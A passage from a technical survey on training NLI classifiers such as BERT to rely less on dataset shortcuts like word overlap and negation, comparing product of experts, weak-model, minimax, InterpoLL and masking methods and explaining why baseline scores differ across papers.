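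Debiasing can work even when the designer has only a rough idea of the shortcut. He et al. added a word naming a label to the start of each hypothesis in SNLI, an older inference dataset, and varied how often it named the correct one. Their bias-only model received the whole hypothesis, as if they knew only that the cue was somewhere in it. When the word named the correct label in 90% of training examples and was random in the rest, standard fine-tuning lost about 20 points on a test set where the word was always random. The debiased models lost at most about five points as the rate increased, but no method worked when the word was correct in every training example. The bias-only model could then predict every training label, which left the main model nothing to learn from, so the designer would need new data.

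### Can a limited model capture the shortcut?

Even when the shortcut is known, the bias-only model's probabilities have to be roughly accurate. If the examples contain no useful information besides the cue, the main model's best output under product of experts is proportional to $q/b$, where $q$ contains the true shares of the labels and $b$ the bias-only model's probabilities. Suppose the true shares are again (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the bias-only output is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the main model does best by giving the cue's label 75%, so it keeps much of the shortcut. If the bias-only output is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the main model does best by giving that label only 4%, so it learns to favor the other labels when the cue is present.

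If a bias-only model also learns part of the real task, product of experts will make the main model less likely to learn that part. The second bias-only model from He and colleagues received all the words of both sentences without their order, which is useful information even though it doesn't determine what a sentence means. Debiasing with this model reduced the MNLI accuracy of the older classifier that ignores word order from 72.2% to 56.3%. BERT lost only 2.4 points, probably because it could learn more from the data than which words occurred.

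Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tested how large the bias-only model should be. They used product of experts with BERT-base as the main model, and tried bias-only models ranging from simple classifiers to BERT-base itself. For word overlap, they tested on MNLI examples in which the premise contains every hypothesis word but the label isn't entailment. Standard fine-tuning scored 28.6%, compared with 38.9% when the bias-only model was the usual logistic regression and 45.3% when it was BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT they tried. Scores generally fell as the bias-only BERT got larger, reaching 37.8% with BERT-base.

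BERT-tiny also lowered accuracy on MNLI's matched development set from 83.8% to 80.0%, while logistic regression lowered it by only 0.3 points. BERT-tiny may have captured the shortcut better, but it probably also captured some of the real task. When Zhao and colleagues combined the best bias-only model for each of several MNLI cues, the main model scored 70.6% on HANS and 81.5% on the development set. When they ran confidence regularisation, they got the same HANS score and 84.7% on the development set.

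The largest bias-only model worked best against claim-only cues in FEVER. Using BERT-base as the bias-only model raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.8% on development claims that a claim-only classifier gets wrong, while using a simple neural network raised it to 87.8%. Zhao and colleagues then combined claim-only and evidence-only models and reached 69.1% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, nearly 11 points above standard fine-tuning. Accuracy on FEVER's development set also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%. This is surprising for a debiasing method because the shortcuts still work on that set, and it suggests that something besides reduced reliance on them contributed to the gain.

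Choosing a bias-only model in this way requires a separate set of examples on which each shortcut fails, so the designer needs to know even more about the shortcut. Adding bias-only models as a precaution can also lower scores. No pair in HANS has a negation in the hypothesis, and when Zhao and colleagues added a bias-only model for that cue, the HANS score sometimes fell.

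## Debiasing when the shortcut is not known

Researchers could build bias-only models for MNLI and FEVER because earlier studies had already found the shortcuts. A new dataset comes without such studies, and the list of known shortcuts for an old one may be incomplete. Removing only the known ones can also make a model worse on some examples. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a simple linear classifier that adds up evidence from the real task and from several independent shortcuts. If a source of evidence points to the right label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, it counts for

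$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the task evidence is right 90% of the time, one shortcut 95% and a second shortcut 90%. Their log-odds weights are about 2.2, 2.9 and 2.2. When only the first shortcut is wrong, the total is $2.2 - 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.5$, so the classifier gets the example right. Removing the second shortcut lowers the total to $-0.7$, and the classifier gets it wrong. When both shortcuts are wrong, removing the second raises the total from $-2.9$ to $-0.7$, but the classifier still gets the example wrong.

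### Why a weak model can replace a hand-built one

Training data alone can't show which features are shortcuts. Alavi points out that two causal explanations can fit the same data equally well but imply that different features will still work on other data. Every method for unknown shortcuts therefore needs an extra assumption, usually that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. If so, a very small or very briefly trained model will mostly learn shortcuts. The examples it gets right with high confidence are probably ones a shortcut solves, and its confident errors are probably minority examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

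In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues tested the assumption that models learn shortcuts first by adding a number code to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. The code named the correct label in 60% to 90% of these examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on a test set where the code was always right and fell to almost 0% on one where it was always wrong. This shows that BERT learns a very simple cue first. Word overlap and negation are less simple cues, so the result may not fully apply to them.

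Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) give better evidence for MNLI's own shortcuts in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, a version of BERT with two layers and 4 million parameters, on MNLI and read through 1,000 training examples that it had labelled wrongly with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most with at least five words shared between premise and hypothesis. In one example, TinyBERT predicted that a premise saying New Kingston "boasts few attractions for visitors" entailed a hypothesis saying it has many.

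Sanh and colleagues don't report how common negation and overlap are among the examples TinyBERT labelled correctly, and five shared words is a loose standard for overlap when the premise is long. TinyBERT's HANS scores are clearer evidence. It was right on 99.8% of the entailed pairs and 0.4% of the non-entailed ones, so it almost always followed the overlap heuristics.

### Training on a small sample

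Utama and colleagues train a second copy of BERT on a small random sample to serve as their weak model. For MNLI, they use 2,000 examples and three epochs. The copy then labels the rest of the training set, and its probabilities replace those of the bias-only model in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation.

The weak model has to be confident as well as biased. When Utama and colleagues trained it on 5,000 examples for a single epoch, it gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 40%. Product of experts with such a model would be close to standard fine-tuning, because nearly equal probabilities hardly change the combined output. Training it for several epochs on fewer examples made it overconfident. They chose the sample size and number of epochs so that the model labelled 60% to 70% of unseen training examples correctly and gave more than 90% of its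 predictions a probability above 0.9. They didn't use the challenge sets to choose these settings.

A weak model of this kind can pick up several shortcuts at once, so it reduces the influence of more examples than a bias-only model built for one shortcut would. To limit the loss of training data, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken its influence during training, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they raise each of its probabilities to the power

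$$\alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}$$

and rescale the results to sum to one. The power starts at 1 and ends at $a$, which they set to 0.8. By the end, an output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has become about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08). If $a$ were 0, all three probabilities would end up equal, and the last steps would be ordinary training.

The table compares BERT's accuracy after debiasing with a bias-only model built for the known shortcut and after debiasing with the small-sample model. With standard fine-tuning, BERT scored 61.5% on HANS and 63.1% on FEVER-Symmetric.

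| Method | HANS, known shortcut | HANS, small sample | HANS, small sample with annealing | FEVER-Symmetric, known shortcut | FEVER-Symmetric, small sample | FEVER-Symmetric, small sample with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 66.0% |

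The small-sample model did nearly as well as the hand-built ones, but Utama and colleagues took the scores for the known-shortcut methods from earlier papers. The 66.2% for product of experts seems to be Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' result on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, while the 63.1% baseline fits version 2, so comparing those two scores means little.

On MNLI's development set, product of experts with the small-sample model scored 80.7%, almost four points below standard fine-tuning. Annealing recovered 1.2 points but lowered the HANS score by 1.7. Confidence regularisation without annealing lost only 0.6 points on MNLI, and it gained more than two points on FEVER's development set. When Utama and colleagues lowered $a$ on the question-pair dataset QQP, the gain on its challenge set shrank, disappearing at $a = 0$. BERT can evidently still learn a shortcut late in training if the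 method stops countering it.

A model trained on only 2,000 examples might learn different things from different samples. To check, Utama and colleagues trained ten such models and divided MNLI's development set by whether a simple overlap model got each example right. The ten models scored 79% to 85% on the examples it got right and 56% to 59% on the others. When a hypothesis-only model was used to divide the set instead, the ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. These models therefore relied on both kinds of cue fairly consistently, although one run stayed at chance.

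### A tiny BERT as the bias-only model

Sanh and colleagues limit the weak model's size instead of its data. They train TinyBERT on the whole training set, freeze it, and then train BERT-base with product of experts. BERT-base then learns less from examples that TinyBERT gets right and more from those that TinyBERT gets confidently wrong, as it would with a hand-built bias-only model.

Sanh and colleagues show that an example the weak model gets confidently wrong still produces a large gradient for the main model after the main model has learned the right answer. In a simplified case with two labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score is $\sigma(m+w)-1$, where $m$ and $w$ are the main and weak models' scores for the correct label and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. At $m=5$, the main model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. If the weak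 model is undecided, with $w=0$, the gradient is only $-0.007$, the same as in standard fine-tuning. If the weak model is confidently wrong, with $w=-5$, the gradient is $-0.5$, the same as standard fine-tuning would produce if the main model were undecided.

Sanh and colleagues also tried adding the main model's ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss. This lets the main model keep learning from examples that TinyBERT solves. The table gives averages over six runs.

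| Model | MNLI development | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI-hard, matched | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% | 69.4% | 43.1% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% | 85.3% | 57.9% |

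On HANS, product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs but lowered it by 17 points on entailed ones. Overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary training loss gave nearly the same overall accuracy, 67.9%, with a smaller drop on MNLI itself.

TinyBERT clearly used negation, a cue in the hypothesis, but training against it changed BERT's accuracy on the matched half of MNLI-hard by less than a point in either direction. On the mismatched half, both versions of this training did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning. Finding a shortcut with a weak model therefore doesn't guarantee that the main model will rely on it less.

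On FEVER-Symmetric, product of experts gained 4.8 points, but the scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, and BERT lost 3.6 points on the development set. TinyBERT reads both the claim and the evidence, so it may learn more than claim phrases. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) compared TinyBERT with a bias-only model that saw only the claim, using product of experts plus ordinary loss with each. BERT scored 62.6% on FEVER-Symmetric with TinyBERT and 65.2% with the claim-only model. Knowing where to look for the shortcut still seems to help on FEVER, though this difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

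The weak model also has to stay weak. Sanh and colleagues tried versions of BERT with up to 41 million parameters as the weak model. With the largest, the main model was right on 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs, but on only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI's development set. Choosing by accuracy on non-entailed pairs alone would therefore have selected the worst model. A weak model that size learns much of the real task, and product of experts then discourages the main model from learning it too.

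A related method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains one model and then trains a second with more weight on the first one's errors. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on BERT with three random seeds. JTT raised the overall HANS score from 52.4% to 58.2%, while product of experts reached 63.8%. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from about 5% to 31%. They also report more than 97% accuracy on entailed pairs, but that would make the overall score about 64% rather than 58.2%, so their figures for JTT are not quite consistent. JTT also still depends partly on knowledge of the shortcut. Alavi lists it among the methods that need examples labeled by whether the shortcut holds, either for training or for choosing settings.

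### Minimax training

A frozen weak model can't respond to what the main model has learned. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, replace it with a small auxiliary network that trains alongside the main model. The auxiliary assigns each example a weight $g_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ and tries to make the main model's weighted loss as large as possible, while the main model tries to make it as small as possible:

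$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The auxiliary does best by giving high weights to examples with high loss. If these are mostly minority examples, the main model can reduce its loss only by learning something other than the shortcut.

Korakakis and Vlachos first train BERT-base normally for three epochs, so that it learns the shortcuts and has a clearly higher loss on minority examples. Then, for each batch, the auxiliary assigns weights to the examples, BERT updates its parameters to reduce the weighted loss, and the auxiliary updates its own to increase it. The auxiliary is much smaller than even TinyBERT. It averages the vectors of the input words and passes the result through three layers. Because it ignores word order and has little capacity, it probably can't memorise many individual examples and has to raise the weight of whole kinds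 of examples instead.

The auxiliary's output lies between 0 and 1, so it could maximise the loss by giving every example a weight of 1. Korakakis and Vlachos prevent this by rescaling the weights to average 1 in each batch. They then add 1 to every weight so that easy examples keep some influence. For example, if the auxiliary gave the two examples in a batch weights of 0.9 and 0.1, rescaling would change these to 1.8 and 0.2, and adding 1 would make them 2.8 and 1.2. The harder example would then count about 2.3 times as much as the easier one, instead of nine times as much.

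The table shows averages over five runs, with two variants that test whether the weights matter.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI development | HANS | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 62.6% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
| Minimax | 83.6% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Minimax without the added 1 | 80.1% | 69.9% | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| Minimax with the weights reversed | 84.3% | 59.6% | 85.5% | 53.2% |

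Minimax gained 10 points on HANS and 7 on FEVER-Symmetric, and lost less than one point on each development set. Without the added 1, BERT lost about four points on each development set and did no better on the challenge sets, so the easy examples contain useful information. Reversing the weights, so that the hardest examples got the lowest ones, lowered the challenge-set scores below those of standard fine-tuning. The gain therefore depends on which examples get the higher weights and isn't just due to longer training.

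The method's results depend on its settings. BERT did worse on HANS when the initial training was much shorter or longer than two or three epochs. Larger auxiliaries improved the HANS score up to a point, but they also tended more towards giving every example a high weight.

Korakakis and Vlachos also list some examples with their weights. One of the highest weights is for an example with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which McCoy and colleagues had also found to contradict the overlap heuristic. The low-weight examples are less convincing. One, labelled entailment, has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues use the same pair to illustrate a hypothesis that does not follow from its premise. The pair probably didn't come from MNLI's training set, so the list is weak evidence that the auxiliary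 recognises shortcuts.

### InterpoLL

The methods so far change how much each example counts. InterpoLL (InterpoLated Learning), which Korakakis and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the vector that represents the example inside BERT. The method has five steps:

1. TinyBERT trains on the dataset and labels every training example. InterpoLL treats the examples it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
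2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, the training program picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
3. It draws a ratio $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5.
4. It mixes the two vectors that BERT's encoder produces for the examples:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j).$$

5. The classifier predicts a label from $z_i$, and all of BERT's parameters update to reduce the loss. Minority examples go through unmixed.

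The vectors come from the special first token in BERT's final layer. Both examples have the same label, so the mixture gets that label too.

Suppose one number in the vector is +1 when word overlap is high and −1 when it is low. A typical entailed pair has +1, and a minority entailed pair has −1. At $\lambda=0.25$, the average ratio, mixing them gives $0.75-0.25=0.5$. For contradictions the signs are reversed, and the mixture has −0.5. Mixing thus reduces the difference between the two labels from 2 to 1, which makes overlap a weaker cue. It doesn't change features that indicate entailment and are shared by both entailed pairs. With a ratio above 0.5, the minority example would outweigh the typical one, and high overlap would indicate contradiction. Korakakis and colleagues found that drawing the ratio from between 0 and 1 worked worse.

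The InterpoLL paper compares its method with its own runs of other methods on BERT-base. The comparison includes GroupDRO, which requires a researcher to divide the training data into groups and then trains the model to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Method | Needs to know the shortcut | MNLI development | HANS | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric |
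|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | – | 84.9% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| Product of experts | Yes | 83.8% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | Yes | 84.7% | 71.9% | 87.1% | 62.4% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 84.3% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 64.1% |
| Sanh and colleagues' weak model | No | 83.8% | 71.8% | 85.6% | 62.1% |
| Minimax | No | 83.5% | 72.4% | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| InterpoLL | No | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 68.7% |

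InterpoLL gained about 13 points on both challenge sets and lost only 0.3 points on MNLI's development set and 0.6 on FEVER's. It beat the next-best method by 3.1 points on HANS and 4.6 on FEVER-Symmetric, well above the standard deviation of less than one point between its runs. Training it on MNLI took five hours, compared with four for standard fine-tuning and eight for JTT. However, Korakakis and colleagues don't break down the HANS scores by label, so some of InterpoLL's 75.6% could reflect a general shift away from predicting "entailment". The comparison also comes from the method's developers, who had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the other methods.

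Some of InterpoLL's gain doesn't depend on finding minority examples. Mixup, an older method that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, raised the HANS score to 69.3%, a gain about half as large as InterpoLL's. LISA, a variant that uses group information to choose the pairs, reached 72.2%. Almost any kind of mixing seems to help BERT on HANS, and choosing minority examples with the same label helps further. The direction of mixing also matters, since accuracy on HANS fell when Korakakis and colleagues mixed majority examples into minority ones instead.

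InterpoLL is much less sensitive to the choice of weak model than product of experts is. Its HANS score stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% whether the weak model was TinyBERT, BERT-base or BERT-large. The score was 75.3% when InterpoLL had no separate weak model and instead used the errors that BERT-base itself made after two epochs. One reason may be that InterpoLL never reduces an example's influence on the loss. If the weak model wrongly puts an example in the majority group, the main model is still trained to predict its label, but from a slightly altered vector.

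Korakakis and colleagues also tested an artificial cue. They prefixed each hypothesis with a label, which was correct in a set share of training examples and random in the rest. When that share was 40%, standard fine-tuning and InterpoLL both scored about 75% on a test set where the prefix was always random. When it was 80%, standard fine-tuning fell to 55.9%, but InterpoLL still scored 72.9%.

### Masking the words that look like shortcuts

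Divergence-based regularisation (*DBR*; Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the words a prediction depends on most, hides them, and trains BERT to give a similar output with and without them. It first applies integrated gradients to an ordinary fine-tuned model to score each word by how much it contributes to the probability of the correct label. Integrated gradients adds up the effect of each word's vector as the vector changes step by step from zeros to its real value. *DBR* treats the highest-scoring words as the suspected shortcut.

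Hiding these words in every example would often remove information the task requires. In a film review, the word "excellent" may contribute most to the prediction because it expresses the reviewer's opinion. Li and colleagues therefore use a method they call soft masking, which hides the words with a probability set for each example. They train a bias-only model on the suspected words alone and calculate the variance of its output probabilities. An output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a variance of 0.24, while (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has a variance of 0.003. They rescale the variances in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and use the result as the probability of hiding the words.

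The main model's loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \mu\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}},\,p_{\text{original}}).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are the same and about 0.15 for the two outputs above. BERT can reduce the second term by relying less on the hidden words.

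| Training of BERT-base | MNLI development, mismatched | HANS | MNLI-hard | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 62.4% | 77.0% | 85.6% | 55.1% | 63.1% |
| Always masking | 83.9% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| Soft masking | 84.5% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% |

Soft masking improved BERT's accuracy modestly, by 6.2 points on HANS and by 4.1 and 3.3 points on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, without reducing it on either development set. It also added 1.8 points on MNLI-hard, where Sanh and colleagues' method had little effect.

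High variance shows only that a few words are enough for a confident prediction, and those may be the words the model should rely on. If a claim says that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, "not" determines whether the evidence supports or refutes it, and a model that gave the same output without that word would be wrong. Masking also addresses word overlap only indirectly, because overlap involves many words at once. This may explain why the method gained less on HANS than minimax or InterpoLL.

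### When the weak model's answers are misleading

Most of these methods treat a weak model's errors as minority examples, but a weak model also gets difficult and mislabeled examples wrong. TinyBERT gets about a third of MNLI's development set wrong. At a similar error rate on the training set, it would get roughly 130,000 training pairs wrong. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 training pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. Other shortcuts, and pairs with high but incomplete overlap, would add many more minority examples, but probably not enough to account for most of the errors.

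Korakakis and colleagues report that TinyBERT, the weak model, misclassified 95.1% of the minority examples in MNLI and 97.1% in FEVER. These figures measure recall, so they don't show what share of the model's errors were minority examples. A model that got every example wrong would have a recall of 100%.

Some of the errors are bad labels. Sanh and colleagues took the 10,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong and tracked its predictions for them during training. These examples fell in what an earlier study had called the "hard-to-learn" region, which contains a large proportion of mislabelled examples. One of the highest-weighted examples that Korakakis and Vlachos list has the premise "Some people do I know", the hypothesis "I do know some people" and the label neutral. The hypothesis seems to follow from the premise, so the label is probably wrong.

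Product of experts can make such mistakes worse. If an annotator labelled a plainly entailed pair as neutral, the weak model will confidently predict entailment, and training will push the main model strongly towards the wrong label. Minimax training has the same weakness, as Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge, because a wrong label also causes a high loss.

Wrong labels might harm InterpoLL less because a mislabelled partner never makes up more than half of a mixture. To test this, Korakakis and colleagues changed 5% of the training labels at random. InterpoLL then scored 64.8% on MNLI and 63.9% on HANS, while minimax scored 35.1% and 34.3%. But standard fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI, which is hard to believe. BERT normally reaches about 84% even though MNLI's unchecked training labels already contain some errors, so another 5% shouldn't halve its accuracy, and something else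 may have gone wrong in the experiment.

The weak model's correct answers can mislead too. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested the assumption that the main model would use the shortcut wherever the weak model does. They used MNLI and FEVER, with bias-only models that were given only part of the input and with models of limited capacity. For between a third and a half of the examples, the bias-only model's behaviour didn't predict the main model's, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the input. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the influence of every example a weak model solves wastes training data. This would help explain why so many of these methods lose accuracy on the development set, even though they gain accuracy on the challenge sets.

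Modarressi and colleagues propose a remedy that compares how the two models reach their answers. They calculate how strongly each input word affects each model's prediction and then measure the similarity $\rho$ of the two patterns, from 0 to 1. The loss is a mixture of the product-of-experts loss and the ordinary one:

$$L=\rho^{*}L_{\text{PoE}}+\alpha(1-\rho^{*})L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^{*}=\rho^{\,\hat{p}_y^{\,\beta}}.$$

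Here $\hat{p}_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label in product of experts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings, both equal to 1 for MNLI. In the earlier pair, the weak model gave entailment 90% and the main model gave it 40%. If entailment is correct, the combined probability is 0.92, and product of experts cuts the loss from 0.92 to 0.08. If the two models used very different words, with $\rho=0.3$, then $\rho^{*}$ is about 0.33 and the loss is 0.64, so the main model can still learn from the example. If both models used the same words, the loss stays at 0.08.

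On MNLI, the remedy matched the HANS score of Sanh and colleagues' product of experts, about 68%, and raised development accuracy from 81.1% to 82.8%. For FEVER, Modarressi and colleagues used a claim-only model, which requires knowing the shortcut. A fixed mixture of the two losses scored 65.2% on FEVER-Symmetric, and the similarity-based mixture scored 67.0%. The standard deviation was about two points over six runs, so the difference could be chance.

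The formula helps much less with mislabelled examples. If the same example were labelled contradiction, the combined probability would be 0.04. Even with $\rho=0.3$, $\rho^{*}$ would be about 0.95, and the loss would stay near the 3.26 of plain product of experts. The loss would therefore still push the main model strongly towards contradiction, whether the pair was a genuine minority example or an annotator's mistake.

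## Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Ranking debiasing methods by the challenge-set scores in their papers would be unreliable, because researchers get very different scores even for BERT-base with standard fine-tuning.

### One model, six baselines

The table compares the baseline in six papers, four of which were mentioned earlier. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) trains a language model to write new inference examples and discards those that strengthen a known shortcut. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains BERT to give similar vectors to examples that share a label but differ in their shortcut features. A dash means the paper reports no score for that set.

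| BERT-base, standard fine-tuning | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) | 52.4% | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues (2022) | 54.4% | – | – |
| Lyu and colleagues (2022) | 61.2% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Utama and colleagues (2020) | 61.5% | – | 63.1% |
| Korakakis and colleagues (2025) | 62.4% | 55.9% | – |
| Modarressi and colleagues (2023) | 62.9% | 56.5% | – |

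Neither Utama and colleagues nor Korakakis and colleagues say which version of FEVER-Symmetric they used, so the placement of their results in the table is a guess based on the scores.

The lowest and highest HANS baselines are more than 10 points apart, about as much as minimax training gained.

The HANS scores also fall into two clusters, at 52–54% and 61–63%. Older papers show the same pattern. McCoy et al. and Bhargava et al. got 54–55%, while Clark et al., Karimi Mahabadi et al. and Sanh et al. all got about 62%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the averages of Wu et al. and Modarressi et al. differ by 8.5 points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. Something in the training setup is probably responsible, but none of the six papers identifies it. The gap is barely visible in accuracy on MNLI itself, where these two groups got 83.9% and 84.7% on the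 matched development set.

### Product of experts, rerun

Several researchers have rerun product of experts, either with the original code or with their own version. Each cell below gives the score with standard fine-tuning, the score with product of experts, and the gain. Because of rounding, the gain may differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores shown.

| Source of the scores | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
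|---|---|---|
| **Bias-only model for a known shortcut** | | |
| Clark and colleagues, first report | 62.4 → 67.9 (+5.5) | – |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, first report | 61.9 → 66.3 (+4.4) | 56.5 → 66.3 (+9.8) |
| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9 → 63.6 (+0.8) | 56.5 → 64.3 (+7.8) |
| Wu and colleagues | 54.4 → 63.4 (+9.0) | – |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 → 69.7 (+7.3) | 55.9 → 61.9 (+6.0) |
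| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4 → 63.8 (+11.4) | – |
| **TinyBERT as the bias-only model** | | |
| Sanh and colleagues, first report | 62.4 → 68.8 (+6.4) | 55.1 → 60.0 (+4.8) |
| Modarressi and colleagues | 62.9 → 68.0 (+5.2) | 56.5 → 62.7 (+6.2) |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4 → 71.8 (+9.4) | 55.9 → 62.1 (+6.2) |
| Lyu and colleagues | 61.2 → 67.3 (+6.1) | 56.5 → 62.2 (+5.7) |

Debiasing with a bias-only model for word overlap or similar cues raises scores on HANS by 0.8 to 11.4 points. The debiased models with the smallest and largest gains score almost the same, 63.6% and 63.8%, so nearly all of the difference between their gains comes from the baselines.

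Some of these rows aren't exact replications. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava built their bias-only model from cues that their own pipeline had found. Modarressi and colleagues used the original source code, but they saw "significant discrepancies" from the published results and therefore report only scores they reproduced themselves. In the rerun, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss gained 3.3 points on HANS instead of 7.4. In-distribution accuracy also differed. Product of experts, from the same paper, lost 0.8 points on FEVER's development set in the rerun, after gaining half a point in the original results.

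### Random seeds

The random seed determines the initial values of BERT's new output layer and the order of the training examples. It barely affects accuracy on MNLI but matters a lot on HANS. Over six seeds, Modarressi and colleagues got a standard deviation of 0.2 points on MNLI's development set and 2.7 on HANS. Over five seeds, Korakakis and colleagues got 0.3 and 1.3.

HANS scores vary this much partly because BERT tends to get many pairs from the same template right or wrong together. The subject-object swaps make up a thirtieth of HANS, and scores on them differed by up to 66 points across McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs, so they alone could move the overall score by 2.2 points. Utama and colleagues cite that study and a 2020 study by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuned BERT is especially unstable outside its training distribution.

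Debiased models can vary even more than the baseline. Wu and colleagues trained BERT five times on each of three versions of their training data. The three versions averaged 62.6%, 65.1% and 67.7% on HANS, with standard deviations of 5.9, 5.6 and 3.5 points, so five runs of each are too few to say which is best. Ravuru and Srivastava got a standard deviation of 4.1 points for product of experts over three seeds, so their average has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

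A small published spread isn't always reliable. Wu and colleagues quote HANS results from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with spreads of 0.6 points for product of experts and 0.2 for debiased focal loss. When Modarressi and colleagues ran the same code, the spreads were 1.9 and 2.8 points.

Results from single runs are even harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues ran product of experts only once per dataset because tuning it was resource-intensive, and their new data raised its HANS score from 63.4% to 68.8%. If its scores vary between runs as much as their baseline's did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so the 5.4-point gain could easily be luck.

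### Training length and test sets

Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs, Lyu and colleagues for five, and Li and colleagues for twelve. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, twenty epochs added only about two points on HANS, so training length alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference between baselines. But it can still distort a small gain if the debiased model is trained for longer than the baseline.

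The choice between MNLI's matched and mismatched development sets has a small effect on overall scores and a larger one on the hard subsets. With standard fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues got 83.9% on the matched set and 84.2% on the mismatched set, but 76.4% and 77.8% on the corresponding hard subsets. Their best new dataset gained 2.6 points on the matched hard subset, so comparing a matched hard score with a mismatched one could hide about half of that gain or exaggerate it by about half.

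Scores on FEVER-Symmetric depend heavily on which version a paper uses. Lyu and colleagues tested the same models on both versions, and the baseline scored 7.3 points higher on version 2. None of their debiasing methods improved on the baseline by that much on either version. The gains also differed between versions, with product of experts gaining 5.7 points on version 1 and 3.5 on version 2, and confidence regularisation gaining 3.2 and 0.9. Subtracting each version's baseline therefore doesn't make results on the two versions comparable.

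Researchers also prepare FEVER's training data differently. Li and colleagues used 242,911 claim–evidence pairs, while Wang and colleagues used 311,000. FEVER's text also has codes such as "-RSB-" in place of brackets, and BERT's tokenizer splits each code into several meaningless pieces. Modarressi and colleagues restored the brackets for every method they tested, but they didn't measure how much this helped.

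Differences like these may explain why baselines vary more on FEVER's development set than on MNLI's. Standard fine-tuning scored 85.2% on FEVER in Modarressi and colleagues' experiments and 88.4% in Korakakis and colleagues', but the two MNLI baselines differed by only 0.2 points. A method that scores 87% on FEVER could therefore be better than the first baseline or worse than the second, depending on which experimental setup it used.

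### Scores copied from older papers

When researchers copy another method's published score instead of rerunning the method, readers see a score from the old setup beside a new baseline.

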